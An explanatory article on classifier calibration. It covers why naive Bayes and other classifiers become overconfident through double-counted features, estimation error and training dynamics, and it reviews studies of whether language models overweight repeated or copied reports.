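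The same waste can occur when every feature is informative. Any set of correlated features can be rewritten as an equal number of uncorrelated combinations, known as principal components. Fan and colleagues consider an example in which half of the components have ten times the variance of the other half, and the classes differ equally on all of them. Here the pairs that reinforce each other exactly balance the pairs that cancel, so naive Bayes is calibrated. But if it has an error rate of 31%, the best possible rule has one of 19%. (Fan and colleagues give 6.7% for the best rule, apparently because they multiplied by a ratio of about 3 where their formula requires its square root.)

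When features are equally informative and equally correlated, naive Bayes makes the best possible decisions, but its log odds are wrong by a constant factor. Dividing the log odds by that factor, which is called temperature scaling, restores the correct probabilities. Rescaling cannot help in the heart rate example, because the classifier gives both patients the same probability.

### Accurate decisions from poor probabilities

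A classifier that chooses between two classes only needs to put its probability on the correct side of 50%. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, give an example in which naive Bayes reports a probability of 0.99 for a class whose correct probability is 0.51. Despite this large error, naive Bayes still makes the best available decision because it chooses the more probable class.

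They also work through a case with two independent pieces of evidence, one of which the data contain twice. Let p be the probability of the first class given the repeated evidence alone, and q its probability given the other evidence alone. With equal priors, the correct rule chooses the first class if

pq > (1 − p)(1 − q)

while naive Bayes squares p and 1 − p in this comparison. The decisions differ only if the two pieces of evidence conflict and have similar strength. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, for instance, the correct probability is 37% and naive Bayes gives 58%. Over the whole range of possible values of p and q, the two rules disagree in about 10% of the area. Outside it, double counting does not change the decision.

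Domingos and Pazzani tested how much this matters in practice by running naive Bayes on 28 public data sets, including medical records, chess endgames and votes in Congress. They split each data set at random 20 times, training on two-thirds of the cases and testing on the rest. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, then a leading decision-tree program, on 19 data sets and less accurate on 9. The difference was statistically significant on 20 data sets, with naive Bayes more accurate on 12 and C4.5 on 8. Average accuracy was 79.1% for naive Bayes and 77.2% for C4.5.

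Domingos and Pazzani measured the dependence between every pair of features within the classes and found considerable dependence in many of the data sets where naive Bayes did well, so independent features do not explain its success. The average dependence in a data set explained only 4% of the variation in the accuracy gap between naive Bayes and C4.5.

Simulations show one reason for such a weak relationship. In *An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance*, Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar (2001) proved that naive Bayes can make the best possible decisions even when one feature completely determines another. For a companion paper, *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier*, Rish generated 500 problems with two features and varied the dependence between them from complete to none. Naive Bayes matched the best possible classifier at both ends of the range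 and did worst in between, where the average loss was still less than one percentage point.

Complete dependence is the case of the copied test result, where accuracy is as high as it can be but double counting is at its worst. These experiments therefore show that dependence is a poor guide to accuracy, but they do not show that it has little effect on calibration.

Rish found that the information about the class lost by assuming independence was a better guide to accuracy. In some simulations this loss was negative, meaning that the features appeared to contain more information about the class under the naive model than they really did. Rish suggests that naive Bayes may have counted the same information twice. Rish treated the negative values as harmless, which is reasonable for a study of accuracy but not for anyone who relies on the probabilities.

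In *Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features*, Kuncheva and Hoare looked for a firmer link between dependence and error by generating 10,000 random problems with two yes-or-no features that were independent in one class and dependent in the other. Stronger dependence raised the maximum possible loss of accuracy, but the actual loss could be zero at any level of dependence. When the features were dependent in both classes, naive Bayes was close to the best possible classifier if the dependence was similar in the two, much as in the middle row of the mailbox table.

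On 23 real data sets, Kuncheva and Hoare found that the accuracy of naive Bayes had a correlation of −0.23 with the strongest dependence between any two features and 0.06 with the average dependence. Its correlation with the largest difference in dependence between classes was much stronger, at 0.72, but larger differences unexpectedly went with higher accuracy. They think this measure mostly reflects how easy the classes are to separate by any method. Some of the problems were harder than others, which is also a reason not to read too much into the weak correlations.

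More recent tests also measured the quality of the probabilities. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on two-class problems from TabArena, a collection of tabular data sets. It scored them by log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.7 if p is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Naive Bayes was among the bottom three and tended to do worse than a model that always gives the base rate, as the forecaster Ames did.

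A calibrated classifier cannot have a higher expected log loss than always predicting the base rate, so a result like this points to miscalibration. Probabilities whose only fault was being too close to the base rate would still have a lower expected log loss, so the likely fault is overconfidence. Manokhin and Grønhaug also tried five recalibration methods on the classifiers. The best reduced log loss by an average of 14%, while the largest average gain in accuracy was about 0.008%.

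### Estimation errors that multiply

Naive Bayes can also be overconfident when its features are independent. It estimates the frequency of each feature from a limited number of cases, and the errors accumulate when it multiplies the estimates. *Multiplication of Learned Probabilities is Dangerous*, a blog post by the computer scientist John Langford, describes this problem.

With m training cases and n features, Langford expects an estimated frequency to be wrong by roughly c/m, for some constant c, if the feature is very rare or nearly universal. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but one group can easily outnumber the other by about √n by chance. The product is then wrong by about c√n/m, which becomes a problem when n exceeds m². For features of moderate frequency, the typical error is larger, about c/√m, so the threshold falls to n = m. Langford adds that if independence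 also fails, the errors can be systematic as well as random.

The bell-shaped model shows why random errors lead to overconfidence. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features and μᵀμ is 1, so a classifier that knew the exact averages would be calibrated and right 84% of the time. A program that estimates the averages from 100 cases gets each one wrong by about 0.1. The squares of these errors add up to about 10, ten times the true signal, and the program cannot distinguish them from real differences between the classes. Its log odds are too large by a factor of about

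1 + n / (m × μᵀμ) = 1 + 1,000/100 = 11

Half of the classifier's predictions have a confidence above 99%, but only 62% of all its predictions are right. Unlike double counting a copied result, these errors also reduce accuracy. Fan and Fan (2008) proved in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* that with enough features, the accumulated noise can make a classifier of this kind no better than random guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. They recommend selecting the most informative features before combining them.

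More training data also helps, although it does not help with copied features. With 10,000 cases instead of 100, the inflation factor in the example falls from 11 to 1.1.

Dependence between features and estimation errors may both have contributed to the overconfidence in Carlos's experiment with first names. A feature such as the last two letters has hundreds of possible values, so some of the frequencies must have been estimated from very few of the 6,354 training names. Training the same classifier on larger and larger sets of names would separate the two causes, because only the overconfidence from estimation errors would shrink.

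## Neural classifiers learn weights jointly and can still be overconfident

Logistic regression adds up evidence the way naive Bayes does, but it fits all its weights together, so a repeated feature gets no extra weight. The last layer of a neural network works similarly. Both can still be overconfident, for reasons unrelated to an independence assumption.

### Fitting all the weights together

For features x₁, …, xₙ, logistic regression calculates

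log odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where b is a constant. Naive Bayes is a linear classifier of this kind too, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*. They call it generative because it models how each class produces its features. Logistic regression is discriminative, which means that it models only the probability of the class given the features.

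The clinic's test has a likelihood ratio of 4. If we code a positive result as 1 and a negative one as −1, logistic regression with one column learns a weight of log 4, or 1.39. If the clerk enters every result twice, the log odds become (w₁ + w₂)x, so only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. The best sum is still 1.39, and a positive result still gives a probability of 80%. Naive Bayes assigns 1.39 to each column, which gives 94%.

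The data don't determine how to split the weight, because weights of 0.69 and 0.69 fit exactly as well as 1.39 and 0. Many programs add a penalty on the squared weights, called L2 regularization or weight decay, which favors the even split because 0.69² + 0.69² is half of 1.39². The penalty also pulls the sum slightly below 1.39, but a little less with two columns than with one, so adding the second column changes the prediction slightly. O’Connor (2020), in the lecture *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, tells students that correlated features "don't 'double count'" in logistic regression, so they can add many features.

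Features that partly overlap work in the same way. In the mailbox where scams and honest raffles both use the phrase "claim your prize", logistic regression with one weight per word comes very close to the correct probabilities:

| Words in the message | Messages | Correct probability of spam | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,240 | 89% | 96% | 89% |
| Only "prize" | 2,560 | 78% | 81% | 78% |
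| Only "claim" | 3,160 | 32% | 50% | 32% |
| Neither | 92,040 | 16% | 15% | 16% |

Both methods here also treat the absence of a word as evidence. In naive Bayes, a message that contains "claim" has 5.7 times the odds of an otherwise identical message without it, compared with only 2.4 times in logistic regression. The close fit is partly luck, since the classifier has three numbers (two weights and a constant) to match four groups. If the effect of "claim" depended strongly on whether "prize" was present, logistic regression would need an extra feature for the pair.

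Joint fitting can also use information that naive Bayes ignores. In the earlier heart rate example, naive Bayes gives heart rate a weight of zero, while logistic regression can learn the negative weight in the correct formula.

### Why log loss discourages double counting

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimize log loss on the training data. For the copied test result, the log loss of naive Bayes rises quickly with the number of copies:

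| Copies of the result | Confidence | Share correct | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 98% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 1.39 |

With three copies, naive Bayes already scores worse than a program that ignores the test and gives every patient a probability of 50%, which would score 0.69. Guo and colleagues cite the general result that expected log loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

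The slope of the loss shows how fitting removes the excess. If p is the predicted probability of spam for a message and y is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine mail, changing the weight wᵢ changes the average log loss at the rate

average of (p − y)xᵢ

At the minimum this is zero for every feature. If a word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the predicted probabilities for the training messages that contain it must therefore add up to the number of those messages that are spam. In the mailbox, 5,400 messages contain "claim" and 3,000 of them are spam. The naive Bayes probabilities for these messages add up to about 3,740. The logistic regression probabilities add up to exactly 3,000, because the fitting procedure would have reduced the weight for "claim" if the total were any higher.

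A neural network for classification ends in a very similar calculation. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) describe it in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of learned features z, and the last layer gives each class k its own weights wₖ and computes

P(class k) = exp(wₖ·z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z)

This formula is called the softmax. With two classes, the log odds are (w₁ − w₂)·z, which is logistic regression on the learned features. Training usually minimizes log loss by adjusting the last layer and the earlier layers together, so two learned features with the same information split the weight that one would get alone. A language model's output layer has the same form, with one class for each token. Base models are often fairly well calibrated.

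This protection holds only if training comes close to the minimum, the training set is large enough to represent new cases, and new cases come from the same distribution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns that a suitable training objective doesn't guarantee calibrated results.

### The amount of data each method needs

The classic comparison of the two methods, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2002), is about accuracy. It showed that with unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, because its accuracy approaches that of the best linear classifier. But logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of features, n, to get close to that accuracy. Under some conditions, naive Bayes needs only a number proportional to log n to get close to its own unlimited-data error rate, which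 is usually higher. Going from 1,000 features to a million multiplies n by 1,000 but only doubles log n.

Naive Bayes learns quickly because it estimates each frequency separately. With m examples and n features, all the estimates are probably within about √(log n / m) of their true values. The errors can add up across features, but if a fixed share of the features is informative, the correct total also grows in proportion to n. The accumulated error then rarely changes the total's sign, which alone determines the decision.

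Ng and Jordan tested the theory on 15 public data sets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test cases. Naive Bayes tended to do better with few examples and logistic regression with many. Logistic regression never caught up on a few data sets, but most of these were too small to show whether it would with more examples. Xue and Titterington ran further experiments in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* and questioned how reliable this pattern is.

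Naive Bayes can be more accurate than logistic regression on a small data set and still be badly overconfident. Logistic regression has its own problem when examples are scarce.

### Overconfidence in a correct model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression is overconfident even under conditions that seem ideal for it. In their setting, the features are independent and standard normal, so double counting can't cause the overconfidence. The labels come from a logistic model, so the method has exactly the right form. There are more examples than features and no regularization.

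They let the number of features n and the number of examples m grow together with a fixed, small ratio between them. Among cases that the classifier gives a probability p above 50%, the true frequency is then always below p, by about

p − true frequency ≈ Cₚ × n/m

where Cₚ is a positive number that depends on p and on the strength of the true relationship. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap, but the gap never changes direction.

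Errors in the estimated weights cause the excess. Think of the true weights as an arrow with n coordinates. The estimated arrow is the true one plus noise, and most of the noise is at right angles to the true arrow, simply because there are so many other directions. The noise makes the estimated arrow too long, so the log odds are too spread out, and it also turns the arrow away from the correct direction. If θ is the angle between the two arrows, the cases with estimated log odds L have correct log odds that vary around an average of

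L × (length of true arrow / length of estimated arrow) × cos θ

Suppose the true arrow has length 1 and there are 10 examples per feature. The standard large-sample formula for the noise then gives the estimated arrow a squared length of about 1.48, and the correct log odds average L/1.48. When the classifier gives 80%, L is 1.39, so the correct log odds average 0.93, which corresponds to 72%. The true frequency is slightly lower, about 70%, because individual cases vary around that average and the curve from log odds to probability flattens toward 100%, so log odds above the average raise the probability less than those below it reduce it. By the same calculation, cases given 90% are right about 80% of the time. The actual gaps between stated probability and true frequency are slightly larger, because the estimated weights in this setting also tend to be too large.

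Bai and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size tested, most of all at the smallest, and the results closely matched the predicted curves.

They also trained a five-class version on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each. The features were neither independent nor normally distributed, but the classifier was again overconfident. To rule out a wrong model as the cause, they used the fitted classifier to generate new labels and trained a second classifier on them. The second classifier was even more overconfident, although its model was correct by construction.

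The result has limits. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of examples grows, the remaining error is about equally likely to be overconfidence or underconfidence. Bai and colleagues also constructed an alternative to the logistic curve that leads to underconfidence, but only for probabilities between 50% and 51%. The theorem assumes no regularization, and regularization generally helps by shrinking the estimated weights. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found that a suitable L2 penalty reduces overconfidence in a similar problem. They also showed that the ideal Bayesian method is calibrated. It averages the predictions of all possible weights according to how plausible the data make them, whereas logistic regression uses a single set of weights and doesn't account for uncertainty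 about them.

Another remedy is to use fresh cases to correct the probabilities after training. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) identifies conditions under which one such correction, Platt scaling, produces calibrated probabilities even with many features, given enough fresh cases.

### Neural networks since 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the small neural networks of the time were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were not. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Another network of that period had an average confidence of 87% but was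 right 72% of the time.

Guo and colleagues varied several features of network design to look for causes. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. It improved with more weight decay, even beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. They suggested a mechanism but did not claim that these relationships were causal. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce log loss further only by becoming more confident. For example, with two classes, doubling the log odds of an image with 99% confidence raises its confidence to 99.99%. This reduces the loss on every training image that the network classifies correctly, but it also makes the network's mistakes on new images more confident.

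One ResNet's training record fits this account. After a planned change in the learning rate, its log loss on test images fell and then began to rise, while its error rate continued to fall from 29% to 27%. The network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it chose the correct class more often.

The remedy that worked best was temperature scaling, which divides every class score by the same number T before the softmax:

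P(class k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the score for class k. The researcher keeps the network fixed and chooses the T that minimizes log loss on a held-out set of labelled cases. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, the method divides the log odds by T, which makes it Platt scaling without the constant B.

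Guo and colleagues measured ECE before and after several corrections:

| Task and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| 20 News articles, averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Reuters articles, averaging network | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

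More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, which can mix the scores of different classes, has 10,100 parameters for CIFAR-100, and fitting them on only 5,000 held-out images raised ECE to 0.255. Vector scaling fits a separate factor for each class, but the factors came out nearly equal, so the networks' calibration errors were mostly in the overall scale of their scores.

Newer neural networks are not always overconfident. Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues, who found that a network's structure affected calibration more than its size did, and that newer designs were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that some recent image classifiers, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer, an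 older design (86.2% compared with 81.8%), but its ECE was higher (0.094 compared with 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The recent networks combine new structures with more pretraining and stronger regularization. Label smoothing, a common form of regularization, trains a network to give the labelled class a probability such as 90% instead of 100%, which would directly lower its confidence.

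They then tested the networks on 95 sets of ImageNet photographs artificially corrupted with effects such as blur and noise. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks. The older ones became extremely overconfident, whereas the recent ones became better calibrated at first because the change offset their underconfidence. A temperature fitted to clean photographs could then worsen calibration. For EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.034 at the most severe level of corruption. An underconfident network needs a T below 1 to raise its confidence, but this is the wrong correction once the images are hard to recognize.

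Results on ordinary photographs also may not carry over to other fields. Hekler and colleagues found that on four sets of medical images, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites Kompa and colleagues' argument that medical image classifiers remain overconfident even after recalibration.

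### When one source starts copying another

Fitting the weights together prevents double counting only for the pattern of overlap in the training data. If that pattern changes, double counting can return.

Suppose a classifier uses reports from two sources to judge whether a claim is true. Half of all claims are true. Each source is right 80% of the time, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. In the training data, the sources err independently, so logistic regression correctly learns a weight of log 4 for each. When both support a claim, the odds that it is true are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so 94% of such claims are true. When they disagree, their reports cancel out and the probability is 50%.

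After training, B stops investigating and repeats whatever A reports. Two supporting reports are now worth no more than one, so only 80% of the claims that both support are true. The classifier still multiplies the odds by 4 twice and gives 94%. Copying only some of the time has a smaller effect:

| Share of B's reports copied from A | Correct odds when both support a claim | Correct probability | Classifier's probability |
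|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 11.7 | 92% | 94% |
| 50% | 6 | 86% | 94% |
| 100% | 4 | 80% | 94% |

The usual checks would not detect this change. A and B are each still right 80% of the time when tested separately, and the classifier's overall accuracy is still 80%. Before the copying began, the sources agreed on 68% of claims, where the classifier was right 94% of the time, and it could only guess on the other 32%, which gave the same 80% overall. Now the sources always agree, so the classifier's average confidence has risen from 80% to 94%.

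The reverse change can cause underconfidence. If B copied A throughout training, regularization would split a total weight of log 4 between them. If B later became independent, the classifier would give 80% to claims that both support, when the correct figure is 94%. A classifier that had put all the weight on A would remain calibrated but ignore B's evidence.

Retraining on recent cases corrects the weights. Temperature scaling also works if the researcher fits T after the copying begins, because T = 2 turns 94% back into 80%. A temperature fitted earlier would be 1 and change nothing. Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling assumes the training, held-out and test cases all come from the same distribution.

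A classifier that gives 94% and is right 80% of the time could therefore be a naive Bayes program with a copied feature, a logistic regression with too few examples, or one whose sources have begun to copy each other. All three could produce the same point on a reliability diagram, and the same temperature would correct it. Neither overconfidence nor the success of temperature scaling is evidence of double counting in particular. Retraining the classifier in different ways separates the causes:

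| Cause | An extra copy of a feature | More examples from the original period | The same number of recent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with a copied feature | More overconfident | No change | No change |
| Logistic regression with too few examples | No change | Less overconfident | No change |
| Logistic regression after a source begins copying | No change | No change | Calibrated |

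Users of a commercial language model can't retrain it in these ways, but they can change the evidence in the prompt, for instance by repeating a report, and measure whether the model's confidence rises.

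## Whether language models double count repeated reports

When four newspapers reprint a news agency's report that a minister has resigned, the reprints add no evidence of the resignation. A reader who mistakes the five articles for independent reports counts one report five times, just as naive Bayes counts a copied test result more than once.

According to the double-counting explanation, language models make the same mistake. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and place the pages they find in the prompt, and several of those pages may share a source. If a model counts these pages as independent evidence, it will report too high a probability. Copies of a report in the training data could have a similar effect when a model answers without searching.

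Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, suggests that language models "conflate repetition with consensus". That claim is about which answers models give. Double counting might also explain their excessive stated confidence, but here that is only a hypothesis.

Copying is common enough for the hypothesis to matter. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Of the 150 linked pairs they examined, 52 carried the same agency story and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches that shared only standard text, such as a login notice. When language models rewrote 200 articles, the search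 linked none of the new versions to the originals.

### How repetition changes answers

Naphade built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with 15,058 web documents arguing for one side or the other. To measure the effect of repetition, Naphade took 200 of the questions, asked a model for its answer, then showed it up to ten documents supporting the opposite answer. In one version, the documents were all different. In the other, a different language model had written them all by paraphrasing a single document.

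| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases | Documents needed: different | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases than after reading different documents. Double counting alone can't explain this difference, because a model that gave every paraphrase the full weight of a new document would change its answer equally often in both cases. Something else must have made the paraphrases more persuasive. They may, for example, have been clearer than the web pages.

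The last two columns cover only the questions on which a model changed its answer. On those questions, it took fewer pages to change an answer when the documents were different than when they were paraphrases. Different documents persuaded Llama more than paraphrases did when it had read only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. When Naphade started with one document on each side, repetition had much less effect on Llama, although paraphrases still had the stronger effect on some smaller models in certain conditions.

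*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes two studies of repetition with different results. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, ACL 2026), 13 open-weight models generally preferred information from institutional sources, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Ross and colleagues (2026) asked questions about fictional material and found that duplicates and paraphrases hardly increased the number of correct answers, while more varied documents increased it a great deal.

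Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people because controversial questions have no agreed answer and a model may already know something about them. They asked four models whether each claim was true, first without evidence and then with one or more reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
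|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three identical reports had a large effect on the two small models, and a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly reduce it. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro either rejected each claim or gave no verdict. Without the note, the share of claims it called true rose from 64% after one report to 76% after three copies, which could be chance. But when Metales and colleagues also allowed it to answer "Unsure", the share rose from 11% to 59%.

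The small models accepted the claims less often with ten copies than with three, so they were not simply adding up the reports. Some of phi4's decline came from answers that ran past the length limit. When a single outlet published all three copies, Llama accepted none of the claims. It therefore seems to have responded to the number of outlets, which is usually a reasonable guide to the number of sources but exceeds it when outlets reprint each other.

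Gemini 2.5 Flash has a different weakness. It accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so repeated reports could raise that rate by at most 7 percentage points. A user who saw only its confident answers to questions with many reprints could easily mistake this weakness for double counting.

### Records and sources

A retrieval system, the program that finds documents for a language model, often divides a long page into several passages. This does not change the evidence, but Liu and colleagues found that it can change the answer. They gave four open-weight models evidence for one side of a question and compared the probabilities that the models' output layers gave to two prepared answers. The table shows the effect on support for the side with the evidence, in percentage points, for 66 claims with human-annotated evidence:

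| Model | Expanding one record from 40 to 160 words | Splitting those 160 words into four records | Merging four separate pieces of evidence into one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.0 | +26.4 | −25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +29.8 | +20.6 | −31.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | +5.0 | +14.5 | −9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +18.9 | +32.7 | −31.2 |

For three of the models, dividing a text into four records had a larger effect than making it four times as long. Results were similar for 138 questions with evidence from the web. Liu and colleagues also ran a control in which both versions of the prompt had six slots, the same headings and the same length, and differed only in how many slots held the evidence. Spreading the text over four slots still increased its influence in all 16 comparisons, so extra headings or a longer prompt cannot explain the effect.

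These models evidently weigh evidence by the number of records rather than the number of independent sources. They therefore double count evidence when several records come from one source, and undercount it when one record combines several sources. For example, a model that reads a single careful summary of four independent investigations may be less confident than the evidence justifies.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models can distinguish repetition from new evidence when the text makes the difference clear. They wrote 500 scenarios in which messengers pass on observations without adding anything of their own, and recorded how often each of 13 models changed its choice between two possible states of affairs. For Qwen3.5-27B, three changes to the reports had very different effects:

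| Change to the reports | Shift in the model's choices |
|---|---|
| Repeating one report | 2.0 points |
| Adding a second speaker who passes on the same observation | 5.7 points |
| Giving the second speaker a separate observation instead | 58.7 points |

This is close to the opposite of double counting. The separate observation also had a large effect on GPT-5.4 (75.0 points) and GPT-6 Sol (42.3 points).

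But the effect depends on what else is in the prompt. In another part of the study, Zhang and colleagues varied the independence of the reports together with the quality of the evidence and the past accuracy of the sources. Independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol may have relied on past accuracy instead, because swapping the track records of two conflicting sources reversed its choice every time. Qwen3.5-9B's response to separate observations also rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points when the prompt included a rule for weighing evidence.

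Whether a model changes its choice does not show whether its probability is correct, or even close to correct. Two independent reports should persuade a reader more than one, but the results so far do not show by how much. To find out whether a model is overconfident, researchers need reports for which they can calculate the correct probability.

### A test with exact probabilities

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali built such a test in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). They note that *Copies or Sources?* (Gao et al., 2026) had already compared language models with exact probabilities, but only for pure copies and fully independent evidence. Reports that share a source often fall between these extremes, because each can add some new information.

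In each of Shao and colleagues' puzzles, a hidden state is either 0 or 1, with a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% for state 1. Two sources each make one reading of the state, which is correct with probability a. Each source then issues three reports of its reading, and each report reverses the reading with probability e. A single report is therefore correct with probability

r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

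because either the source and the report are both right or their two errors cancel. Shao and colleagues kept r at 0.65 in the main test and varied δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. This correlation fixes e through the equation

e(1 − e) = (1 − δ) × r(1 − r)

The reports are independent when δ is 0, because the source is always right and errors arise separately in each report. When δ is 1, every report repeats the source exactly, so two extra reports add no information.

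One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Three reports from the same source that agree have a likelihood ratio of

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [ae³ + (1 − a)(1 − e)³]

To express this in independent reports, take its logarithm and divide by log 1.86. At δ = 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2.87 and the weight is 1.70 reports. The last column below gives the correct probability when all six reports agree and the prior is even:

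| Correlation δ | Source is right | Report reverses the source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Correct probability if all six agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 83% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 78% |

The formula for the effective number of independent features gives slightly higher weights at the two middle levels, 1.88 and 1.36, because it assumes errors that follow a bell curve instead of yes-or-no reports.

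Shao and colleagues generated 2,976 puzzles, 744 at each level of correlation, and asked four commercial models for the probability that the state was 1. The prompt contained everything needed for an exact calculation, including the prior, a, e, r, δ and the source of each report. They later gave the puzzles to two open-weight models with a slightly different prompt. From all the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source:

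| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not double count. Their answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of the 2,976 puzzles, respectively.

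Claude Haiku 5.5 is the clearest case of double counting among the commercial models. When the reports were perfect copies of the source's reading, it gave three of them almost as much weight as three independent reports. If all six reports agree and the prior is even, its weights imply a probability of about 97%, but the correct figure is 78%.

Double counting explains only part of this excess. Haiku gave three independent reports the weight of 3.9, which is 30% too much. A general tendency to exaggerate evidence could produce that error. Dividing all of Haiku's weights by 1.3 roughly corrects for it and leaves 2.0, 1.7 and 2.2 at the three higher levels of correlation, where the correct weights are 1.7, 1.3 and 1.0. So Haiku seems to have both exaggerated all agreement and made too little allowance for shared sources. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 show the same pattern.

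GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake. It gave agreeing reports too little weight at every level of δ, and far too little at every level except δ = 0.6. More than half of its answers repeated the prior. Double counting cannot explain these errors, because the model used little of the evidence.

The models also differed in how much they could reason before answering. Opus and Sol used a low level of reasoning, while Shao and colleagues ran Haiku and Luna with reasoning switched off. Haiku could still write out some steps in its visible answer. When a later prompt told it not to, its average output fell from 189 to 15 tokens, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Calculating the exact probability takes several steps, so a model that has to answer at once may use a simpler method, such as counting the reports. The comparison cannot show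 whether Haiku would still double count if it used the same level of reasoning as Opus.

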